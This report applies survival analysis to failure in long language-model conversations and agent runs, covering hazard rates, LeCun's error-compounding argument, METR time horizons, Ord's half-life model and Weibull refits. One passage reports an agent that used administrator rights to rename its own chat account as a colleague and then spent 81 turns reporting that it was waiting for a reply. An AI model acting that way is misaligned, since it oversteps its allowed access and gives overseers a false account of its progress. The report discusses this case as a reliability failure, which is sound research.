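# Memoryless and path-dependent failure in long AI conversations and agent runs

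## What it means for failure to have a memory

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, read text and write text in response. People hold long conversations with them and also run them as agents, which work through a task on their own by calling software tools and acting on the results. Either use can go wrong at any point. An assistant may abandon a correct answer it gave ten minutes earlier, or help with a request it should have refused. An agent may delete the wrong file on its fortieth action.

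How the chance of failure changes as a conversation or task grows longer is an open question with three rival answers. The chance may stay the same throughout, so that a long conversation is equivalent to many short ones in a row. It may fall the longer a conversation has gone well. Or it may rise after an early mistake, a build-up of irrelevant text, or a drift out of the character that the developers trained the model to keep. Statisticians have long used survival analysis to study similar questions about patients and machine parts, and *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied it to conversations with nine language models.

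### What a model reads before it replies

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. A step is one action of an agent, such as a tool call, and its result. A run is one whole conversation or attempt at a task. The context is the text the model reads before each reply, including its own earlier outputs.

That last point is what makes memory possible. Training fixes a model's internal parameters, and a conversation does not change them. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the full conversation again with every request. (A newer option stores the conversation on the server for a few minutes, and the model works from that copy.) Each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, and recent Claude models by default also keep their earlier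 reasoning in the context. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how the software can replace older turns with a summary written by the model when a conversation outgrows the available space. The model then has only that summary of the early part of the run.

Earlier assistant messages do not have to come from the model, as Anthropic notes, so researchers can write or alter them and watch what the model does next. This report calls that method injected history. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-8B a ledger to keep, with a counter that had to go up by one at every step. Without interference, the model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the model's past output, adding ten to the counter at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and had still not returned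 to the right one when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

Earlier steps can also affect later ones by changing things outside the context. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent had administrator rights on the company chat and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wiping the context would have removed the false assumption that Alex had received the message, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

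Failure has a memory, or is path-dependent, when what happened earlier in a run changes the chance that the run fails at the next step. It is memoryless when that chance is the same at every step, whatever has happened so far. A model might reread pages of its own mistakes and be exactly as reliable as before, so the presence of earlier mistakes in its context doesn't by itself show that failure is path-dependent.

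### Hazard and the survival curve

The basic quantity is the hazard, written λ_t: the chance that failure first occurs at step t, given that it has not occurred before. Suppose that 1,000 runs begin and 10 fail at step 1. The hazard there is 10/1,000, or 0.01. If 20 of the remaining 990 fail at step 2, the hazard at step 2 is 20/990, about 0.02, because the runs that have already failed no longer count. The survival curve S_N is the share of runs that have not failed by step N, here 970/1,000 after two steps. The same figure comes from multiplying the chances of getting through each step:

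S_N = (1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × … × (1 − λ_N) = Π(1 − λ_t)

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this product is exact no matter how strongly the steps depend on one another, because each factor assumes that every earlier step went right.

Multiplying across steps is no longer exact when ordinary per-step accuracy replaces the hazard. Lin and colleagues give a two-step example in which a single fair coin toss decides both steps, so that both succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives one quarter, but the agent completes both steps half the time. If step 1 instead succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, per-step accuracy is still one half, but the agent never completes both.

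In the memoryless case every λ_t equals the same number λ, and the product collapses to

S_N = (1 − λ)^N

With a hazard of λ = 0.01 per step, 90% of runs survive 10 steps, 37% survive 100 and 13% survive 200. Survival reaches one half when 0.99^N = 0.5, which gives N = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 68.97, so it drops below one half at step 69. Wang and colleagues use this figure to illustrate how quickly overall success falls when each step succeeds 99% of the time. Cutting the hazard to 0.001 moves the halfway point to step 693.

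The formula also shows why this kind of failure is called "memoryless". Among runs that have survived M steps, the share that survive N more is S_(M+N)/S_M, which is again (1 − λ)^N. A run that has survived 500 steps is as likely to survive the next N as one that has just begun. This is why proponents of this view can give an agent a half-life, as physicists do for a radioactive atom.

### A falling curve, a changing hazard and a dependence on history

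Long runs fail more often than short ones, but this does not show that models get worse as they go on. A survival curve falls whenever the hazard is above zero, even if the hazard is constant, so Serval examines hazards instead of survival. The curve's shape is more useful than the fact that it falls. On a logarithmic scale, a constant hazard gives a straight line, a rising hazard bends the line downwards, and a falling hazard flattens it.

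A hazard can change with time without depending on anything the model has done. Serval's ledger task also required the model to recognise records it had seen before. The hazard of a recognition error rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. Part of that rise comes from the task's schedule, because a repeat of a record from 300 steps ago cannot occur before step 300. The hardest items therefore arrive late in every run, regardless of what happened earlier. But the model also flagged new records as old ones more often, once in 3,860 new records before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. Elapsed time, context length and the number of records to remember grew together, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

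The hazard does not always rise over a run, either. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 agent runs modelled on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps the agent could wait or claim the smaller reward, and a claim ended the run. Across all eight models, about 6% of runs ended at the first step, and the hazard then averaged less than 1% a step. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly flat hazards, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had an early spike, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had two peaks.

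Failure can also depend on history, meaning that two runs at the same step, facing the same demand, have different hazards because of what came before. Both Lin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues write this run-level hazard as λ_t(h), where h is the run's history. Averaging it over all runs that have survived to step t gives the plain λ_t, which can hide large differences between runs.

The average hazard across runs can stay flat even when failure is strongly path-dependent. Suppose 1,000 runs have survived so far, of which 900 have a clean context and 100 carry an unnoticed mistake. If the hazard per step is 0.5% for the clean runs and 5.5% for the others, the average is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%, though no single run has that hazard. Now suppose about one clean run in 200 picks up a mistake at each step. These new cases keep the ratio of clean to contaminated runs at nine to one,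 so the average hazard stays at 1% indefinitely. The survival curve is then 0.99^N, identical to the memoryless one, even though a mistake multiplies a run's hazard by eleven. Wang and colleagues build a three-state model on this idea that also lets runs recover.

The average hazard can also fall when no individual run becomes safer, if the high-risk runs leave early. Risk differed between runs in the marshmallow experiment, where agents told to play a child had, compared with agents playing an adult, 8.65 times the odds of claiming at any given step. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) likewise proves that a curve pooled over many tasks cannot reveal how the hazard changes within any one of them.

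### Few survivors and unfinished runs

Late hazards are hard to measure because few runs last long enough to provide data. Of 1,000 runs with a constant hazard of 0.01, about 49 are still going after 300 steps, and the expected number of failures at the next step is about 0.5. In Serval, the recognition hazard of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, appeared to double after step 200. Only 56 steps at risk came after that point, and Serval drew no conclusion from them.

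Many runs also stop before they fail. Li and colleagues ended their conversations after eight turns, Bogdanov and colleagues ended theirs after 20 steps, and a run can halt because the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read, is full. Statisticians call this censoring. They handle it by counting such a run as at risk for every step it completed, then removing it from the denominator. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail by step 50, 60 hit a budget limit there, and 3 of the remaining 30 fail by step 100. Survival to step 100 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Treating the 60 unfinished runs as successes gives 87%, and excluding them gives 68%. This method assumes that stopping is unrelated to the risk of failure. If users leave conversations that are going badly, the survival estimate will be too high.

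### First error or final failure

A hazard is defined for a particular event, and the choice of event can determine in advance whether earlier mistakes matter. Wang and colleagues follow reliability engineering in defining an error as a deviation in the system's state and a failure as a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. An agent that notices and corrects a malformed tool call has made an error but has not failed.

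If a study stops observing each run at its first error, the effect of one error on the next cannot influence the result, because every run still under observation is free of errors. Li and colleagues do this, keeping only conversations that open with a correct answer and following each until its first inconsistent answer. Other parts of the history, such as mounting pressure from the user or the length of the context, can still affect the hazard.

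Memory starts to matter once a run can survive or repair an error. Suppose two agents each make an error at 1% of steps as long as the previous step was right. After an error, agent A still has a 1% chance of getting the next step wrong, while agent B has a 50% chance. Both reach their first error after 100 steps on average, and their first-error curves are identical. But if a run fails only when two steps in a row are wrong, the average time to failure is 10,100 steps for agent A and 202 for agent B.

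Real agents can make a mistake and still complete the task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with human annotators marking the first mistake in each. After a first mistake, the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. A wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. A first-error curve drawn from the same runs would not show this ratio. Lin and colleagues add that agents that retry a failed call or revise their plan violate the common mathematical assumption that one failed step makes the whole run fail.

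*Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses (1 − ε)^T as its baseline for agent tasks, where ε is the chance of failure per step and T is the number of steps. One model, Qwen3 30B, solved 75.8% of short tasks. If a task about four times as long were equivalent to four short ones in a row, the model should solve 0.758^4, or 33%, of these longer tasks. It solved 22.2%. *Beyond pass@1* attributes shortfalls like this to errors that persist. That explanation can work only if runs carry errors for a while before failing. If success required every step to be right, clustered errors would raise the success rate above the baseline, as in the coin example where both steps succeed on heads, and the shortfall would need another cause. Harder tasks are an obvious candidate. For another model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent completed the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on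 very long ones, and runs that end so early have had little time to accumulate errors.

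## The case for a constant chance of failure per step

The best-known use of the formula (1 − λ)^N against language models is by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. He presented it in March 2023 at a New York University debate on whether these models need sensory grounding to understand meaning. His argument relies on the models being autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on all the text so far.

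LeCun pictures every possible answer as a path through a branching tree, with the correct answers on only some of the branches. He calls e the probability that any given token takes the answer off those branches. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is one in 1,000, a 100-token answer is right 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. In posts reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can reduce e, but not that it can eliminate the problem. On a slide for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) called the exponential decline "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He still called auto-regressive models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

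The formula holds only if e is the same at every token. Critics usually discuss this as an assumption that errors are independent. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself called that a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether training might instead pull a model back towards the truth. If e shrinks fast enough as an answer goes on, the chance of a correct answer stops falling. For example, if e is 1%/t² at token t, the chance levels off at about 98%.

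The formula also makes no allowance for correcting mistakes. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that a model can write a wrong answer while reasoning and then revise it. Whether this breaks the formula depends on what counts as leaving the tree of correct answers. If a grader looks only at the conclusion, a mistake that the model later repairs doesn't count as leaving, so e covers only the mistakes it fails to repair and could be far smaller than the rate at which it makes mistakes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, likewise accepts the algebra and treats the assumptions as an empirical matter, especially for systems that use a verifier to check their output.

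LeCun's slide gives no value for e, so the argument doesn't specify the length at which models stop being useful. A model that got half its million-token outputs right would have an e of about 7 in 10 million. Long successful outputs are therefore compatible with the formula, though they weaken the case for a redesign.

### Measuring tasks in human time

A more recent version of the argument rests on data from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR defines the length of a task as the time a skilled human needs to complete it. For most tasks, it pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Agents attempt the same tasks, and a program marks each attempt as a success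 or a failure.

For each agent, METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. That length is the agent's 50% time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

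Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months. Their strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

### Ord's half-life model

Why should an agent that can do an 8-hour task struggle with a 16-hour one, if the second is just one 8-hour task after another? The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate on tasks of length t is then

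S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, now also the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, each of which can end the attempt. If the subtasks are equally long, carry the same independent risk and must all succeed, the success rate falls exponentially with their number. More generally, the model requires only that the chance of success depends on the total time, not on how the work is divided, so that one hour-long task carries the same risk as four 15-minute tasks in a row. If S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, then S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b) for any lengths a and b, and exponential curves are the only declining curves with this property.

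An agent with a one-hour half-life has a hazard of about 1.15% per human minute. The table compares its success rates with those of an agent that follows a logistic curve like METR's, with a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Those horizons are close to METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Time a human needs | Success with a constant hazard | Success on the logistic curve |
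|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

The curves stay within about four percentage points of each other on tasks of up to an hour, so short tasks do little to distinguish them. They differ more on tasks several times longer than the horizon. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted about as well as METR's overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve and has one adjustable number, while METR's has two. He called for a formal statistical comparison.

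The model predicts that an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. With a one-hour half-life, the 80% horizon is about 19 minutes, the 90% horizon 9 minutes, the 99% horizon 52 seconds and the 99.9% horizon 5 seconds. For any agent, the predicted ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered to be within the margin of error. Taken at face value, the estimates imply an average hazard of about 1.5% per human minute up to 15 minutes and 1.1% from there to 59 minutes.

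METR also found nearly identical doubling times for the two horizons, 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%. This match doesn't favor a constant hazard over other survival curves. A constant hazard that halves every seven months would produce it, but Ord points out that a survival curve of any other shape would too, provided that progress cuts the hazard by the same factor at every length.

Ord described the evidence as "merely suggestive", expected the hazard to be only roughly constant, and did not know whether the pattern would hold on other sets of tasks. If it did, he thought it would indicate that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also said that memorylessness would be surprising in agents that reason.

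METR's data on people appeared to fit a constant hazard less well than its data on agents. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. People may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or the chart may mix people of different abilities, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard. Ord noted that mixing easy and hard tasks could flatten the agents' curves in the same way. In February 2026, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord added a note to the essay's web version accepting that agents' hazards probably decline as a task goes on.

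### Why small gains in accuracy lengthen the horizon

LeCun used compounding errors as an argument against language models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same algebra to argue that further investment in them may be worthwhile. They assume that a model gets each step right with constant, independent probability p and never corrects itself. Its chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to the required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the horizon in steps:

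H_s = ln(s)/ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step. At a required success rate of 50%, this gives the halfway points from the previous section, 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. At 90% accuracy the horizon is only 7 steps.

Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point of accuracy, but it removes nine-tenths of the errors. When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, −ln(p) is almost equal to 1 − p, so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the horizon, as when going from 98% to 99% raises it from 35 steps to 69. Going from 80% to 81% removes only a twentieth of the errors, and the horizon stays at 4 steps.

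Sinha and colleagues conclude that horizons can grow exponentially while gains in step accuracy shrink. For the unrounded horizon to go from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. A benchmark of short tasks would show progress slowing over that period, even though the length of task the model could complete kept doubling.

The same sensitivity makes the formula hard to use for prediction. If a test of single steps puts accuracy at 99%, give or take half a percentage point, the 50% horizon could be from 46 to 139 steps. The prediction also depends on accuracy staying constant. Sinha and colleagues assume this only for illustration, since accuracy fell during runs in their own experiments.

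### Different tasks are not different moments in a run

The main objection to Ord's argument is that METR's data do not track risk within a run. METR compares separate tasks of different lengths and records whether each attempt succeeded, not when it failed. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved others, and the share it could solve halved with each extra hour of task length, METR's method would find a one-hour half-life even though no run faced a risk that accumulated with time. Zhao's proof about pooled curves, described in the previous section, shows this more generally.

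Ord's model predicts that longer tasks are harder, because a longer chain of subtasks gives an agent more chances to fail. But its assumption of a constant chance of failure per step would not hold if the individual steps in longer tasks were harder too. METR chooses tasks that do not split easily into independent pieces. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. There is some evidence that long tasks can be harder from the start. In *Beyond pass@1*, GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before the first subtask far more often on very long tasks than on short ones, and extra length alone should not make the first subtask so much riskier.

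Repeated attempts at the same task are also evidence against all tasks having the same hazard. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around one-third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same hazard per human minute, the success rate on each of these tasks would be between 40% and 63%. Six independent runs, the number METR usually makes, would then all succeed or all fail on only 3% to 7% of the tasks.

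Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If runs were independent and followed METR's logistic curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. They also estimated that difficulty for AI systems hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, an agent that succeeded on 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute ones. Human time appears to be a poor measure of exposure to risk over that range, although it predicts difficulty well across the whole suite.

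The half-life model could still hold if each task has its own constant hazard, close to zero for tasks an agent always solves and high for tasks it always fails. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote, and the repeated runs do not rule it out. But it undermines the original evidence for the model, which was an exponential fit to the whole suite. Mixing different constant hazards produces a curve that falls more slowly than an exponential, so that fit would no longer be a reason to believe the hazard is constant within each task.

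Someone who knows only the length of a task drawn from METR's suite can forecast success from the fitted curve, whatever causes the failures. The cause does matter when forecasting repeated attempts. If every run has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts at a task will succeed 87.5% of the time. If the agent always solves a third of tasks, never solves another third and has a 50% chance per run on the rest, the figure is 62.5%.

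### METR's measurements by late 2026

Agents improved faster than METR could build long tasks to test them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger suite, and the results mostly fell within the earlier confidence intervals. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The suite had only 19 software tasks estimated to take more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

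Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that the task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish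 a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Agents did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

The pace of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

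Under Ord's original model, an agent with a half-life of one 40-hour working week has an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take about another 22 months to reach 40 hours. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would be very sensitive to faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach a 99% success rate.

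## The case that risk falls as a run survives

Ord's half-life model describes an agent with one number. Letting the hazard rise or fall during a task takes a second, and the simplest standard way to add it is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ stands for a length of time, not for the hazard as in earlier formulas. It is the time by which 63% of runs have failed, and changing it stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The other number, k, sets how the hazard changes over time. Li and colleagues give the Weibull hazard as

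h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1)

which is a rate per unit of time. When k is 1, the last factor is always 1 and the hazard stays at 1/λ, so the curve is Ord's exponential. When k is above 1 the hazard rises, as it does for parts that wear out. At k = 2 it doubles whenever the elapsed time doubles. When k is below 1 the hazard falls, and at k = 0.6 each doubling of the elapsed time cuts it by 24%.

Writing the curve in terms of the 50% horizon T₅₀ makes it easier to compare with Ord's:

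S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

An agent with k = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of one hour has a 35% success rate on a two-hour task (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52, and 2^(−1.52) ≈ 0.35) and a 20% success rate on a four-hour task. With a constant hazard and the same horizon, the rates would be 25% and 6%. If the agent with k = 0.6 gets through the first hour, it has a 70% chance of getting through the second. If it gets through four hours, it has an 80% chance of getting through the fifth.

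However, the agent has a higher hazard at the start than the constant-hazard agent. Its hazard is about 3.6% per human minute at one minute, 1.4% at ten minutes and 0.7% at an hour, while the constant-hazard agent's stays at 1.15%. The 99% horizon is the time t at which (t/T₅₀)^0.6 equals log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145. With a one-hour median, t is 0.0145^(1/0.6), or 0.00086 hours, which is about 3 seconds. The table compares three values of k for agents with the same one-hour median.

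| Time a human needs | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

### Hamilton's refit and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data on agents and people, and estimated k to be below 1 for every model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that the estimates cluster around 0.6 for AI models, compared with about 0.37 for people. Zhao gives Hamilton's range for state-of-the-art models as 0.6 to 0.9.

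This analysis led Ord to give up the constant hazard in February, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull includes the exponential as a special case and so always fits at least as well. The agreement across models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they attempted much the same tasks. Anything about those tasks that flattens one model's curve, such as a mix of easy and hard ones, will tend to pull k below 1 for all of them.

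Newer models improved almost entirely in λ, which lowered their hazard at every task length, while k hardly changed over the years. If that continues, the 99% horizon will grow as fast as the 50% horizon but from a much lower base. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes at k = 0.6, compared with 35 minutes under a constant hazard. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, reaching a 99% horizon of 40 hours would take about three years, rather than 22 months under a constant hazard.

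The fits for individual models are less certain than the overall pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so Ord expected it to have a low k, closer to that of humans. Instead, its k was close to that of other models, while its λ was close to that of humans. This puzzled Ord, who suggested there may be too little data on any one model.

### Two curves that fit about equally well

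METR's own curve is a close competitor. Survival statisticians call it log-logistic, and in their notation it is

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

where β sets the steepness. Ord reports that it fitted slightly better than the Weibull in Hamilton's comparison. The log-logistic hazard also falls throughout when β is 1 or less, so for most models the choice between the curves does not affect the direction. When β is above 1, the hazard rises before it falls. In Zhao's fits β was above 1 for 15 of 32 models in METR's first data release, including o3 and GPT-5 by a small margin, but for only one of 20 models in the second.

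The two curves differ most at the extremes. In the fits Ord discusses, the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the log-logistic's, but the ratio depends on the fitted parameters. With a one-hour median and k = 0.6, the Weibull's 99% horizon is 3 seconds, while a log-logistic curve with the same slope at the median has a 99% horizon of 14 seconds, about five times as long. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before considering the data, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and much useful work requires 99% reliability.

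In March, METR (2026) compared the Weibull with about a dozen alternatives. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and checked the curve's predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. The Weibull and most other versions of the logistic did almost as well, and the differences among them were small.

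METR also found that a few failures on easy tasks can change the whole curve. The logistic curve puts a strong model's success rate on the shortest tasks very close to 100%, but real models occasionally fail them, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Doing better on short tasks should not make an agent worse at long ones, so the drop in the 50% horizon comes from the choice of curve.

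Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, which lowers the estimated k. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. To correct for this, it simulated adding more noise and extrapolated backwards to a data set with none. For Opus 4.6, the correction cut the Weibull 50% horizon by 39% to 6 hours 49 minutes and raised the 80% horizon by 9% to 1 hour 14 minutes. The ratio of the two horizons implies a k of about 0.5 before the correction and 0.66 after, which is still well below 1, though METR regards the size of the correction as very uncertain.

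### Task length and time at risk

Even a precise estimate of k would describe how success changes with the time a task takes humans, which METR (2026) distinguishes from how long an agent can work on its own. A k of 0.6 therefore does not mean that an agent is less likely to fail at its hundredth step than at its tenth.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, shows how the same data could arise without any risk that unfolds over time. The Bradley–Terry model underlies ratings of the kind that chess players have. A player of strength a beats a player of strength b with probability a/(a + b). *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats the length of a task as the strength of an opponent. If the agent's strength is T₅₀ and the task's is t, the agent succeeds with probability

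S(t) = T₅₀/(T₅₀ + t)

This is METR's curve with β = 1. Read as a survival curve, it has a hazard of 1/(T₅₀ + t), which halves between the start and the 50% horizon. But the formula treats each task as a single contest with the agent, with longer tasks harder to beat, and does not describe the agent's survival from minute to minute within a run.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, which is another reason to distrust a single k. In survival terms, success barely declines over that range and then starts to fall again. The hazard therefore drops to almost nothing and then rises, which a Weibull hazard with a fixed k cannot do.

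Repeated runs of the same task contain more information than a single curve. Zhao used them to look for a falling hazard within METR's tasks and found no evidence of one.

### Chains that outperform the independence prediction

METR's long and short tasks are unrelated, so nobody can calculate from results on the short ones how often an agent should complete a long one. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, allowed this calculation by building long tasks out of short ones. They tested 19 models on work with APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another.

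Their generator creates a simulated online service, which they call a world, and adds subtasks to it one at a time. A typical subtask opens with a failed request, perhaps because an access token has expired, and the agent must fix the problem and return a result. Each new subtask starts from the state left by a successful run of the previous one, and some require an identifier that only an earlier subtask produces. A separate test model must solve each new subtask in at least three of ten attempts before the generator moves on. If neither repairs nor a fresh proposal achieves this, the chain stops. Eleven worlds reached the full 20 subtasks, and two stopped at 5 and 14.

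The models also attempted every subtask on its own. If failures were independent, the chance of completing a chain would be the product of the success rates on its subtasks. Wan and colleagues calculated this product separately for each model and world, so differences in single-subtask success rates between models or worlds could not create a gap between the predicted and observed completion rates. For chains of two subtasks, both rates were about 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%.

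If the observed rates are treated as a survival curve, they imply a hazard of about 8% per subtask over the first two subtasks and about 0.7% over the next 18. However, a chain of 20 is a separate task from a chain of two, with its own final subtask, so the two hazards don't come from earlier and later parts of the same run.

Wan and colleagues suggest two explanations, the first of which is that the result is an artifact of grading. The agent receives one compressed instruction centred on the last subtask. The grader checks the final answer, the final state of the world, and the few earlier states on which later work depends. Half of the successful runs on 20-subtask chains used 14 calls or fewer, less than one per subtask. If an agent effectively had to get only about seven of the 20 subtasks right, independent failures at the average rate would already give a success rate of roughly 74%.

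The second explanation is that success is correlated within a run. A model that completes a world's early subtasks also tends to complete the later ones, so failures are concentrated in some runs instead of occurring independently at each subtask. This can happen even if the model doesn't become more reliable as it works, because some worlds may suit it better than others or contain a trap that catches nearly every run.

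The 74.4% success rate covers nine worlds, because Wan and colleagues excluded two in which no model passed the longest chains. Most of the failures, 169 of 219, came from two of the nine, where models passed only 4.2% and 17.9% of runs. In the other seven, models passed about 92% of 20-subtask chains, almost the same as the 93% on single subtasks. In most of the failed runs, the agent brought the world to the correct final state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Longer chains lowered the success rate mainly because agents then faced a few difficult endings.

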